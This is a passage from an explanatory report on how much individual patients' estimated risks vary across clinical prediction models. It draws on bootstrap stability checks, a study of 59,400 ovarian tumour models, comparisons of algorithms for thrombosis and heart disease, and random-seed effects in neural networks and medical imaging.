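| Model | AUROC | Median effective sample size | Smallest effective sample size | Standard deviation at a risk of 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 2,532 | 12 | 0.005 |
| Elastic net | 0.82 | 1,930 | 59 | 0.006 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 353 | 3 | 0.014 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 193 | 2 | 0.018 |
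| Random forest | 0.82 | 4 | 1 | 0.128 |

All five also had good calibration, with slopes between 0.96 and 1.04 (1 is ideal). A hospital comparing them on the usual measures would have no reason to prefer one. For half of the patients, though, the random forest's estimate was no more certain than a death rate observed in four people. Logistic regression did well for the typical patient, but one patient still had an effective sample size of only 12, although the model was trained on 23,034 patients.

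Thomassen and colleagues used the software's default settings for the random forest, without tuning, so its figure shouldn't be generalized to all random forests. With 752 GUSTO-I patients, Riley and Collins found an average MAPE of 0.047 for a forest with default settings. Limiting its trees to three levels reduced this to 0.019, the same as for the lasso.

### How a bootstrap check can mislead

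The most common mistake is to leave out a modelling step when refitting the model. If an algorithm chose the predictors and the developers bootstrap only the final equation, they treat that choice as certain. Riley and Collins cite a 1989 study in which Altman and Andersen bootstrapped the whole process, including predictor selection, and got much wider intervals for individual patients than the final model alone had suggested.

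Ruiz, Mateu-Estivill and colleagues (2026), in *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly*, show how much feature selection can matter. They used features of MRI scans to predict which of 49 patients with acromegaly, a hormonal disorder usually caused by a pituitary tumour, would respond to a drug. An algorithm selected three features, and the resulting model had an AUROC of 0.73 and a calibration slope of 1.08. When they repeated the whole process in 1,000 bootstrap samples, the average MAPE was 0.176. The algorithm chose the first feature again in 50.5% of the samples, the second in 27% and the third in 15.5%.

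The study's headline AUROC of 0.80 comes from a different model. The researchers picked its three features by hand from those the algorithm had chosen most consistently. They did not bootstrap this model, and they warn that it is probably at least as unstable. Selecting features by hand is hard to repeat on 1,000 resampled datasets, which is a good reason to specify an automatic selection rule before the analysis starts.

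The reselection percentages are only rough. In simulations, Wallisch, Dunkler and colleagues (2020, *Selection of variables for multivariable models*) found that the bootstrap does not estimate them consistently, whereas drawing smaller samples without replacement does. The selected variables can also change between resamples without changing a patient's estimated risk much. For example, if two blood markers are closely correlated, a model may use either one and give nearly the same estimate.

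Each refit should also repeat any tuning and data splitting. In one of Riley and Collins's examples, setting aside 300 of the 752 patients to recalibrate the shallow random forest raised the average MAPE from 0.019 to 0.045, mainly because it left fewer patients for training. A bootstrap without the split would not have shown this increase. For methods that involve chance, such as neural networks, the random starting point should vary between refits. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, found that it can change a patient's estimate even when the data stay the same.

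A complete bootstrap can still give the wrong uncertainty for flexible models. Thomassen and colleagues tested the method on simulated outcomes, where they could calculate the correct effective sample sizes. The ordinary bootstrap was accurate for logistic regression and the elastic net. Its values were much too high for the random forest, which made the risk estimates look more certain than they were. They were too low for the neural network. A parametric bootstrap did better. It keeps the patients and their predictor values, generates new outcomes from the fitted model's risks, and refits the model to those outcomes. The researchers kept the tuning settings fixed in these simulations, so it isn't clear how well either method captures the uncertainty that tuning adds.

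An average MAPE can also hide unstable estimates for the patients who matter most. When an event is uncommon, the average mostly reflects the many patients with low and fairly stable risks. In Pate and colleagues' samples of 1,434 women, the typical model had an average error of only 1.75 percentage points, well within the 5-point limit in some sample-size guidance. Yet the same models' estimates for women at 9–10% risk spanned 14.4 points. Riley and Collins therefore advise plotting every patient's MAPE against the original estimate whenever a study reports the average.

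Resampling cannot add patients whom the developers never recruited. The GUSTO-I subset has 28 patients in shock among 1,214, so about one in ten random samples of 100 would include nobody in shock. Every bootstrap sample drawn from one of those samples would also lack patients in shock, and the spread would not reveal that they were missing. Riley and colleagues warn that small or unrepresentative samples may understate the real instability for this kind of reason. In small samples, the bootstrap can also distort the spread by drawing the same outlier several times.

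A stability interval is not a confidence interval for the patient's true risk, because bootstrap estimates cluster around the estimate from the original sample, which may be far off. In Riley and Collins's simulation, one training sample gave an estimate of 0.14 for the person whose true risk was about 0.5. A developer who had only that sample would get a range around 0.14 that might not include 0.5. Another reason Riley and Collins avoid the term "confidence interval" is that an individual's true risk is hard to define when no fitted model is true.

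In the two-test example, suppose each hospital trains its single-test model on 100,000 patients. For a patient who is positive on test A and negative on test B, the first hospital would report a risk of 0.857, with a 95% range of about 0.854 to 0.860, and the second would report 0.069, with a range of about 0.067 to 0.071. Both ranges correctly describe how little each model would change with a new sample, but neither includes 0.40, the frequency of disease among patients with those two results.

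## The ovarian cancer study of 59,400 models

Barreñada and colleagues varied the choices that a bootstrap keeps fixed, including the algorithm, the definition of tumour size and the hospital the training patients came from. They defined 594 ways to build a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, trained each version on 100 different samples and compared the resulting risks for each of 100 women.

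### Building one model in 594 ways

The main data came from 1,122 women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium between 1999 and 2015. The researchers excluded 100 of these women from all training and used their data as a fixed test set.

Their preferred model was a logistic regression with six predictors. Two are yes-or-no questions: whether there are tumours on both ovaries, and whether the tumour has papillary projections (small growths inside a cyst) with blood flow. The other four are continuous: age, the largest diameter of the tumour, the proportion of it that is solid, and the blood level of CA125, a protein often raised in ovarian cancer. The researchers modelled these four with splines, which let the risk follow a smooth curve instead of a straight line. Each spline takes two parameters, so the model has ten. A standard calculation for a model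 of this size, assuming a prevalence of 37% and an AUROC of 0.88, gave a minimum of 359 training patients, and the researchers used 400.

They then tried 33 ways of modelling the data. Of these, 27 were logistic regressions that combined three choices:

- how to handle the continuous predictors: straight lines, splines, fractional polynomials (another kind of curve), a split at the median or a split into four groups
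- whether to keep all six predictors or let an algorithm drop weak ones, using a strict or a lenient cut-off
- whether to add a ridge penalty, which shrinks the predictors' weights

These choices give 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations, but the researchers didn't use the penalty with fractional polynomials, which leaves 27. The other six variants were random forests and XGBoost models, each with two fixed settings for tree size and one tuned setting.

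The researchers also made six versions of the data by combining two ways of measuring the tumour and its solid part (diameter or volume) with three ways of handling missing CA125 values, which affected 31% of the Leuven women. They predicted the missing value from the other five predictors, filled in the median of women with the same diagnosis, or gave the model an indicator that the value was missing. Finally, the training patients came from Leuven, Malmö or Rome.

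The researchers combined 33 modelling variants with six versions of the data and three hospitals, which gave 594 scenarios. Each scenario had 100 training samples, so every woman in the test set received 59,400 risk estimates. They repeated the whole process with training samples of 2,000 and 10,000.

### Synthetic patients

Leuven had only 1,022 women left for training, too few for separate samples of 10,000. The researchers therefore used synthpop, an R package that generates artificial patients with patterns similar to those in real records. They generated 100,000 patients for each hospital, some with missing CA125 values, and drew the training samples from these, but they tested the models only on real patients.

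The synthetic patients closely resembled the real ones, except in the proportion of solid tissue, which is hard to imitate because many tumours have none and others are entirely solid. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with samples of 400 real patients, drawn from 1,022 women in Leuven, 1,048 in Malmö and 1,131 in Rome. When they varied everything, the mean 95% range was 0.46, the same as with synthetic patients. When they varied only the training sample, it was 0.22 for the preferred model in both analyses.

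Two random samples of 400 from the real Leuven data have about 107 women in common, roughly a third of the distinct women in each. The researchers suspected that this overlap made the real-data analysis understate the uncertainty, but the averages for the preferred model and for all models together show no sign that it did.

This check was not possible at sample sizes of 2,000 or 10,000. Results at those sizes depend on how well the artificial population represents real women and, as with a bootstrap, on which kinds of patients the original records included.

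### The main results

The table gives the results for the 100 test patients. Decision uncertainty is the share of models that disagree with the majority about whether a woman's risk reaches the referral threshold of 0.1.

| What varied | Training size | Mean AUROC (range across models) | Mean 95% range (lowest to highest patient) | Mean decision uncertainty | Median relative utility (range across models) |
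|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample only | 400 | 0.92 (0.89 to 0.93) | 0.22 (0.01 to 0.65) | 0.06 | 0.05 (−0.61 to 0.49) |
| Training sample only | 2,000 | 0.92 (0.91 to 0.93) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.36) | 0.02 | 0.20 (−0.02 to 0.49) |
| Training sample only | 10,000 | 0.93 (0.92 to 0.93) | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.01 | 0.18 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Everything | 400 | 0.92 (0.79 to 0.98) | 0.46 (0.07 to 0.91) | 0.12 | 0.16 (−2.2 to 0.82) |
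| Everything | 2,000 | 0.93 (0.84 to 0.98) | 0.41 (0.06 to 0.95) | 0.11 | 0.18 (−2.0 to 0.82) |
| Everything | 10,000 | 0.93 (0.83 to 0.98) | 0.39 (0.06 to 0.98) | 0.11 | 0.18 (−1.5 to 0.84) |

When only the training sample varied, using 25 times as many patients cut the mean 95% range from 0.22 to 0.04, about as much as expected from the square-root rule. When everything varied, the same increase cut it only from 0.46 to 0.39. At 10,000 patients, a typical woman's range was about ten times as wide across the full set of models as with resampling alone. The mean AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row, and the average calibration error stayed between 0.09 and 0.11, where 0 is perfect.

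Relative utility rescales net benefit so that the better of two simple policies, referring everyone or referring no one, scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. In the test set, 49 women had a malignant tumour and 51 a benign one, so referring everyone has a net benefit of 0.49 − 0.51/9, or 0.433, and a perfect model has 0.49. The median relative utility of 0.18 therefore corresponds to a net benefit 0.01 higher than that of referring everyone. This is equivalent to sparing nine of the 51 women with benign tumours a referral while still finding every cancer.

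The models with negative values did worse than referring everyone. Some were versions of the preferred model trained on 400 patients, which is more than the recommended minimum. But relative utility is very noisy in a test set this small. Each additional missed cancer lowers it by 0.18, as much as the median model's entire advantage over referring everyone.

### Which choices moved the estimates most

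The next table breaks down the spread by source. In each row, one source varies and the rest stay at the preferred settings for that algorithm.

| What varied | Algorithm | Models compared | Mean 95% range at 400 | At 2,000 | At 10,000 | Decision uncertainty at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample | Logistic regression | 100 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Training sample | Random forest | 100 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
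| Training sample | XGBoost | 100 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Modelling | All | 33 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Modelling | Regression only | 27 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Modelling | Tree-based only | 6 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Data | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Data | Random forest | 6 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Data | XGBoost | 6 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
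| Hospital | Logistic regression | 3 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Hospital | Random forest | 3 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Hospital | XGBoost | 3 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The claim that other sources dominate estimation uncertainty holds only for large training samples. For a developer who uses logistic regression on 400 patients, random variation in the training sample (0.22) matters more than the form of the regression (0.14), the version of the data (0.11) or the hospital (0.15). At 2,000 patients the four matter about equally, and at 10,000 random variation in the sample matters least.

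Tree-based methods also benefit much less from a large sample. The random forest's range fell only from 0.26 to 0.17, although its AUROC was as good as logistic regression's. One likely reason is that a forest can keep dividing a larger dataset into small groups, so each estimate still depends on relatively few patients.

The 95% ranges in the column for 10,000 patients can't be used directly to rank the sources, because the rows compare different numbers of models. For logistic regression, the range is 0.18 for modelling, 0.11 for hospital and 0.09 for data, but the hospital and data ranges come from only three and six estimates per patient. With so few estimates, the 95% range is practically the distance between the highest and the lowest, which tends to grow as more models are added. If estimates follow a bell curve, this distance averages 1.7 standard deviations for three models and 2.5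 for six, while the 95% range across a very large number of models is 3.9. On that assumption, 0.11 across three hospitals corresponds to about 0.25 across many, and 0.09 across six versions of the data corresponds to about 0.14, so the hospital would matter more than the modelling.

These conversions are rough because three hospitals are far too few to establish the shape of a distribution, but they help explain why the total range is so large. If the sources were independent, their squared ranges would add up to roughly the square of the total range. Combined this way, the unadjusted figures for training sample, modelling, data and hospital give a range of 0.23, well below the observed 0.39. The adjusted figures give 0.34.

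Decision uncertainty also suggests that the hospital matters most. With three models, a woman's decision uncertainty can only be 0 (all agree) or 0.33 (one disagrees with the other two). An average of 0.08 therefore means that one hospital's model gave a different recommendation from the other two for about a quarter of the women.

### How much of the spread comes from poor alternatives

We could learn little about defensible models from the range of 0.39 if it came mostly from models that no competent developer would use. Some of the 594 scenarios include weak choices, such as unnecessarily splitting predictors into two groups, which Barreñada and colleagues list among the practices that experts discourage. The median CA125 level in Leuven was 44, so a model that splits at the median treats a woman with a level of 45 the same as a woman with 3,000, and differently from a woman with 43.

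Filling in missing CA125 values with the median for women with the same diagnosis is a more serious problem, because a doctor using the model doesn't yet know the diagnosis. The researchers also filled in missing values in the test set, where 26 of the 100 women had no CA125 result. If they used those women's diagnoses to do it, they gave the models information about the diagnosis they were meant to predict. Missing results would be replaced by one value for women with cancer and another for women with benign tumours, and a tree-based model could learn to recognise both.

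The results fit this explanation. AUROCs above 0.95 appear when the version of the data varies, but not when only the training sample, the modelling or the hospital does. Across the six random forests with different versions of the data, the largest 95% range for any woman rose from 0.63 with 400 training patients to 0.93 with 10,000. More training data would have reduced chance variation, but it helps a model recognise a leaked value. For logistic regression, which can't easily single out one value, the largest range with 10,000 patients was 0.59. So this one variant may explain much of the study's most extreme result, a woman whose estimates covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 1.

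Median splits and diagnosis-based filling-in affect 270 of the 594 scenarios. Removing those scenarios would probably narrow the overall range, but the published tables don't show by how much.

A patient's estimated risk can also depend on which hospital supplied the training data. The median CA125 level was 23 in Malmö, 44 in Leuven and 74 in Rome, and the tumours in Malmö contained the least solid tissue, so the prevalence of cancer was probably lowest in Malmö and highest in Rome. The supplement's counts of malignant tumours can't be used to check this, because they put Leuven at 18% while the article gives 37%. A model trained at a hospital with more cancer tends to give everyone a higher risk. With logistic regression and 10,000 patients, the AUROC was 0.92 whichever hospital supplied the training data, but the calibration error ranged from 0.02 to 0.16. When all the training data came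 from Leuven, the calibration error stayed between 0.10 and 0.13.

A hospital with enough data of its own could correct much of such a shift by adjusting the model's intercept. The study doesn't report the spread after this correction, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement routine recalibration would remove. All of the disagreement matters to a woman whose hospital adopts a model from elsewhere without checking it.

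Several other features of the study make the spread too small. The most important is that all the models used the same six predictors, whereas developers of real models often choose different ones. The cardiovascular models by Pate and colleagues show how much risk estimates can change when predictors are added. Experts can also make different choices when given the same data. *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions* (Steyerberg, 2026) describes a project in which 29 teams analysed the same data to find out whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams used 21 different combinations of explanatory variables, and their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The project estimated an association rather than individual risks, but developers of prediction models also have to choose which variables to include.

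The three hospitals also had more in common than hospitals in general would. The Leuven examiners, for instance, followed the standard terms and definitions of an international research group on ovarian tumours. Barreñada and colleagues think that most of the limitations of their data and scenarios led them to underestimate the full uncertainty. (They also note that cancer was common in their data, which widens the ranges.)

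The 27 regression variants provide the most cautious evidence that modelling choices matter. All used the same predictors and Leuven patients, and none had an AUROC below 0.89 when trained on 10,000 patients. Their mean 95% range was still 0.11, more than twice the 0.04 from the training sample. Some variants used median splits, so even 0.11 may be a little high for a strict set of good models. On the other hand, many of the 27 must have been nearly identical. With 10,000 patients, an algorithm that drops weak predictors will usually keep all six if they are informative, and a tuned penalty will be very small. The variants then differ mainly in how they handle continuous predictors, which leaves about five distinct models.

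### Deciding which models count

The limits of a 95% range across models depend on which models the researchers put on the list. Suppose nine models give a woman a risk of 0.10 and a tenth gives her 0.40. The 95% range is then about 0.30. If the researchers add 90 slight variations of the first nine models, only one model in 100 disagrees and the range falls to zero, although nobody has learned anything new about her. Decision uncertainty also depends on the list. A value of 0.11 means that 11% of the models on this list disagreed with the majority, not that another hospital's model would have an 11% chance of disagreeing.

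The same problem arises in multiverse analyses, which repeat an analysis under many reasonable choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) calls the choice of alternatives the most consequential decision in such an analysis, and warns that a million nearly identical versions would make a result look robust. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) recommends using a small set of scientifically plausible models rather than every possible combination.

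*A traveler's guide to the multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) suggests sorting choices by whether the options are equivalent, not equivalent or of uncertain status. In the ovarian cancer study, splines and fractional polynomials are plausibly equivalent. So are diameter and volume, even though the median proportion of solid tissue in Leuven was 0.21 by diameter and 0.01 by volume. That difference is expected, since volume grows with the cube of diameter and 0.21³ is about 0.01, and a model trained on either measure can take it into account. Splines and median splits are not equivalent, because splitting discards information.

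The choice of algorithm is harder to classify, and *Making Uncertainty Visible* reports the same difficulty in one of its own case studies. In the ovarian cancer data, logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost had almost the same average AUROC, which is a reason to treat them as equivalent. But the random forest's estimates were four times as variable at 10,000 patients, so a developer who cares about stable individual risks has a good reason to prefer logistic regression.

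Another approach is to admit models by their performance. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines good models as those whose error is within a tolerance, chosen for the application, of a reference model's error. Computer scientists call this set of models the Rashomon set. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a method by Coker, Rudin and King that reports the full range of a prediction across such a set. Adding near-copies of a model hardly changes the full range, so this method avoids the problem with percentiles, but one bad model can widen the range considerably.

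A tolerance can also come from a statistical test. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained groups of 50 medical imaging models and treated models as equally valid if a test couldn't distinguish their accuracy from that of the best one. Such a test can be very lenient when there are few test images. In one group of breast ultrasound models, all 50 qualified even though their accuracy differed by up to 16%. The ovarian cancer study would have the same problem with such a test, because an AUROC of 0.92 measured on 49 women with cancer and 51 without has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.86 to 0.98.

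Performance alone would be a poor filter for the 59,400 models. If the diagnosis did leak into some of them, those models would have some of the highest AUROCs and would pass any test of discrimination. Researchers should therefore exclude models that use information unavailable at the bedside before they look at performance. They can then drop options known to be worse and merge variants that turn out to be nearly identical. Last, they should apply a performance limit that covers calibration as well as AUROC.

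How strict to be about which scenarios to include depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how much a woman's estimate depends on which published model her hospital uses should include median splits, because published models use them. Barreñada and colleagues count differences in researchers' skill and habits as a source of uncertainty, and their full set of scenarios suits this question fairly well, apart from the diagnosis-based imputation. A developer who wants to know how much equally careful colleagues would disagree needs a narrower set of scenarios, with models from other hospitals recalibrated to local patients and some variation in the predictors.

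Neither set can be complete, and Steyerberg considers it impossible to quantify the uncertainty fully because there are too many possible models. But the researchers have published every model's risk estimates for the 100 women, so anyone can start on the narrower question without a new study by removing the 270 doubtful scenarios and recalculating the ranges.

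## Changing only the algorithm or the random seed

The 59,400 ovarian cancer models differ in many ways at once. To see how much a single choice matters, researchers can train several algorithms on the same patients and predictors. They can also train one algorithm repeatedly on identical data and change only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices during training.

### Five algorithms for deep vein thrombosis

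Deep vein thrombosis is a blood clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg, which can be fatal if part of it travels to the lungs. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) compared five algorithms in 6,087 patients with suspected thrombosis, of whom 1,146 (19%) had it. Every model used the same six predictors: age, sex, active cancer, previous thrombosis, the result of a D-dimer blood test (positive or negative) and whether another diagnosis was at least as likely. The standard calculation for logistic regression gives a minimum of 266 patients, and the dataset was about 23 times that size.

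| Model | AUROC | Calibration | Risk for one patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | Good | 0.011 |
| Neural network | 0.84 | Good | 0.012 |
| Ridge regression | 0.84 | High risks slightly too low | 0.028 |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | Too low in part of the range | 0.10 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | Too high in part of the range | 0.00 |

A support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates patients with and without the disease, and a second regression converts each patient's position relative to that boundary into a risk. The researchers measured performance in the same patients they used to build the models, so the AUROCs may be a little too high, especially for the more flexible methods.

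Because a missed clot can be fatal, the researchers set the decision threshold at 0.02. The patient in the last column has a risk above this threshold with ridge regression and the support vector machine, and below it with the other three models. Another patient had a risk of 0.36 with logistic regression, 0.37 with the neural network and 0.03 with the random forest.

Much of this disagreement comes from poor calibration. The forest's risk estimate is the share of its 1,000 trees that predict thrombosis. If 36% of similar patients have a clot, most do not, so most trees predict no clot and the share can be close to zero. This probably explains the forest's estimate of 0.03.

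Ridge regression has a milder problem, which is that its penalty pulls every estimate towards the average risk of 19%, making high risks a little too low and low risks a little too high. The error looks slight on a calibration plot that runs from 0 to 1, but because of it, no patient had an estimated risk below the 0.02 threshold. Ordinary logistic regression put about 1,550 patients, a quarter of the total, below it, and only about 2% of them had thrombosis. So two versions of logistic regression with the same AUROC would lead to different decisions for a quarter of the patients. Recalibration would probably remove much of that difference.

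Logistic regression and the neural network were both well calibrated, and their estimates for these two patients differ by at most 0.01. Across all patients, their estimates were highly correlated and usually led to the same decision. The study is therefore good evidence that similar AUROCs can hide poor calibration, but weak evidence that well-calibrated algorithms disagree. The predictors also leave little room for disagreement, because all except age have only two possible values and together divide the patients into only 32 groups.

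The article's classification results seem to show a much larger difference between these two models, but the network's figures don't fit the rest of the study. Its reported sensitivity of 0.82 and specificity of 0.75 would put about 3,900 patients below the threshold of 0.02, and about 5% of them would have thrombosis. In a well-calibrated model, fewer than 2% of patients below that threshold should have it. The researchers may have calculated these figures at a different threshold.

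### Heart disease and ovarian tumours

Models can disagree even when the algorithm stays the same. Stern's example of poor agreement between heart attack models comes from *Equally valid models gave divergent predictions for mortality* (Steyerberg, Eijkemans and colleagues, 2005), which examined five logistic regression models. Three came from earlier studies and had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.78 in the GUSTO-I patients. The researchers developed the other two on GUSTO-I itself, and these reached about 0.82. The three older models overestimated risk on average. Adjusting the intercept could correct that, but the differences in predictors would remain.

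Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, came closer to isolating the effect of the algorithm. They applied 19 techniques to the records of 3.66 million English patients to estimate ten-year cardiovascular risk, and all but one used the QRISK3 predictors. The models all had C-statistics of about 0.87. Yet for patients whose QRISK3 risk was 9.5–10.5%, a random forest predicted risks of 2.9–9.2% and a neural network predicted risks of 2.4–7.2%.

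Both of these ranges lie entirely below the QRISK3 band, mainly because of censoring. A patient who moves away after three years is censored, because nobody knows whether she had a heart attack in the other seven. QRISK3 accounts for this, but many machine learning methods need a yes-or-no outcome. The researchers' versions counted censored patients as free of disease, which made the risks too low. The neural network's risk minus the QRISK3 risk was between −23.2 and +0.1 percentage points for 95% of the differences, so the network's estimate was almost never higher.

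Of the study's 223,815 patients with a QRISK3 risk above 7.5%, 57.8% would fall below that level under another model. But many would do so because the other model made a known mistake, which a calibration check would reveal.

Censoring explains less of the variation among patients with nearly the same QRISK3 risk. If the forest had lowered every risk by the same proportion, these patients would still have had similar estimates, but their estimates ranged over 6.3 percentage points. Some of that range could also come from censoring, because younger patients left their practices more often and ignoring censoring would lower their risks more. But when the researchers repeated the analysis without censored patients, the risks changed in size and varied just as much. That analysis has its own bias, because it keeps a patient who had a heart attack in year two but drops one who moved away that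 year. Even the same algorithm gave patients different risks when the researchers tuned it in different software packages.

Surgery reveals whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, so censoring doesn't arise. In *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy*, Ledger, Ceusters and colleagues (2023) trained six algorithms on data from 5,909 women, using the nine predictors in the ADNEX model, and tested them on 3,199 women from a later period. Standard regression, the random forest, XGBoost and the neural network all had an AUROC of 0.92 for separating benign from malignant tumours. Ridge regression had 0.90 and the support vector machine 0.89. The six models' highest and lowest estimates of the probability that a tumour was benign differed by at least 0.2 for 29% of the women, and by at least 0.3 for 16%.

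These gaps are measured across all six models, so one bad model could account for many of them, and the support vector machine was clearly the worst calibrated. Disagreement varied widely between pairs of models. At the referral threshold of 0.1, XGBoost and the neural network disagreed on only 3% of the women. The neural network and the support vector machine disagreed on 30% when the researchers left out the blood marker CA125.

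Even so, the network and the support vector machine had the same net benefit, 0.33, compared with 0.31 for referring everyone. This can happen if the women whom only one model refers include about one cancer for every nine benign tumours, the exchange rate at a threshold of 0.1.

Among models with similar overall performance, the algorithm seems to affect patients' estimated risks, but less than the widest of these gaps suggest. In the study with 594 scenarios, adding tree-based methods to the regression variants raised the mean 95% range from 0.11 to 0.18, even with 10,000 training patients.

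### How the seed changes a neural network

A neural network calculates a risk by passing the predictor values through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the sum and sends the result to the next layer. The weights start at random values. The training algorithm takes a small batch of patients, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error for that batch, and moves on to the next batch. The seed determines the starting weights and the order in which patients enter the batches.

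Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error. In logistic regression the error has a single minimum, so an algorithm that reaches it arrives at the same weights from any starting point. A neural network has many minima with nearly equal error. Some are equivalent, since swapping two units changes the weights but not the risks. Others fit the training patients about equally well but give new patients different risks. The starting weights and the first few batches can determine which minimum the network reaches.

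Miller and Blume measured how much this matters by training each of several models 100 times. In one set of runs they drew a new training sample each time, and in another they changed only the seed. They used simulated patients, so they knew each patient's true risk. Two of the five predictors were noise. The table gives the average 95% range for patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5.

| Model | New samples of 500 | Seed only, 500 patients | New samples of 5,000 | Seed only, 5,000 patients |
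|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard solver | 0.260 | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, trained in batches | 0.240 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.389 | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.069 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.491 | 0.137 | 0.154 | 0.093 |

When the sample of 500 training patients changed, a typical patient's predicted risk varied over a range almost twice as wide with the two-layer network as with logistic regression. Even with the same training patients and settings, changing the random seed moved a typical patient's predicted risk across a range of 0.14.

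In Miller and Blume's full results, the seed range for the two neural networks was 10% to 28% of the resampling range with 500 patients and 54% to 65% with 5,000, across all levels of true risk. Their description of the seed's effect as comparable to that of resampling the data is unsupported for the smaller sample and fairer for the larger one. With ten times as many patients, the two-layer network's resampling range fell to less than a third of its original size, as expected from the square-root rule, but its seed range fell only to about two-thirds. The seed is therefore a bigger concern, relative to the sample, for developers with large datasets than for those with small ones.

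*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) also reports an effect of changing the training data, in an experiment with 253 decision trees that predict whether a person is employed. The trees disagreed less when only their settings and seeds differed than when the training data varied too.

Small models can also depend on the seed. Logistic regression trained in batches has six parameters and a loss function with a single minimum, yet with 5,000 patients its seed range was 0.105, slightly larger than the two-layer network's. This is probably because each batch moves the weights in a slightly different direction, so they keep moving around the minimum until training stops. The standard solver uses all the patients at every step and gave the same answer every time.

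These results don't show how much the seed matters when the AUROC is high. Miller and Blume matched their models on accuracy and log loss (a measure that penalises confident mistakes most heavily) and didn't report an AUROC. In their simulations, the models classified about 74% of patients correctly, which suggests an AUROC of roughly 0.8. Miller and Blume also found wider ranges for neural networks than for logistic regression in the GUSTO-I data, where accuracy was 92–93%. But about 93% of those patients survived, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would have been just as accurate.

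### Predictive multiplicity in medical imaging

Computer scientists call it predictive multiplicity when many equally accurate models give different predictions for the same individual. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) traces the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, who called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In 2001, Breiman noted that small neural networks with different starting weights could reach different solutions with about the same error rate.

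Networks that read medical images have millions of weights and often reach AUROCs above 0.9. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, trained one such network 50 times to recognise 14 findings on chest X-rays. Every run used the same 78,468 training images and the same starting weights, so only the order of the batches differed. For emphysema, the average AUROC was 0.923, and 95% of the runs fell within a band 0.012 wide. But on a typical image, the highest of the 50 risk estimates was about 21 times the lowest. If the images were ranked by estimated risk of emphysema, an image's lowest and highest estimates would place it 48 percentiles apart on average.

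The differences were small in absolute terms. The average estimate for emphysema was 0.023, and an image's estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.010. Most images have risks close to zero, so a tiny change can move an image past thousands of others in the ranking. That matters if a hospital uses that ranking to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, but much less if it acts only on risks above 0.5.

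Recent imaging studies often repeat training with several seeds but report only overall performance. For example, *Breast cancer detection and classification via a robust deep learning approach* describes a mammography network trained with 100 seeds. The AUROC was 0.987 with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the accuracy was 97.1%. Two runs can disagree about an image only if at least one of them misclassifies it, so two typical runs, each with an error rate of 2.9%, would disagree about at most 5.8% of the images. The published figures don't show where between zero and 5.8% the actual rate falls.

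The difference in sensitivity between two runs tested on the same images gives the minimum share of positive images that they classify differently. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* reports results from five seeds of a network that looks for the parasite that causes Chagas disease. The AUROC ranged from 0.916 to 0.961 and the sensitivity from 79.6% to 88.5%, so the runs with the lowest and highest sensitivity must have disagreed about at least about 9% of the positive images.

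The seed can have a larger effect when a network is tested on images from a different source than its training images. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* describes a network that detects diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral. In its main run, the AUROC was 0.984 on images from the collection used for training and 0.795 on images from another collection. Across four seeds, its sensitivity on the second collection ranged from 16% to 35%. Of the 457 referable cases, the run with the highest sensitivity detected at least 87 that the run with the lowest sensitivity missed. Part of this variation may occur because all the estimates shift relative to the cut-off, which recalibration could correct.

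*Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* found a similar contrast across five seeds. The AUROC varied by about 3% of its average value, while sensitivity and specificity varied by 6% to 21%. Partly because the AUROC is stable, the paper recommends comparing models mainly by AUROC when nobody has validated a threshold. That is reasonable for choosing between architectures, but a patient's result depends on whether their estimated risk is above or below a threshold.

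Lockfisch and colleagues measured how often the networks within each of their groups of 50 disagreed about an image. The networks in a group differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% in one group that classified blood cells to 50% in one that read breast ultrasound scans.

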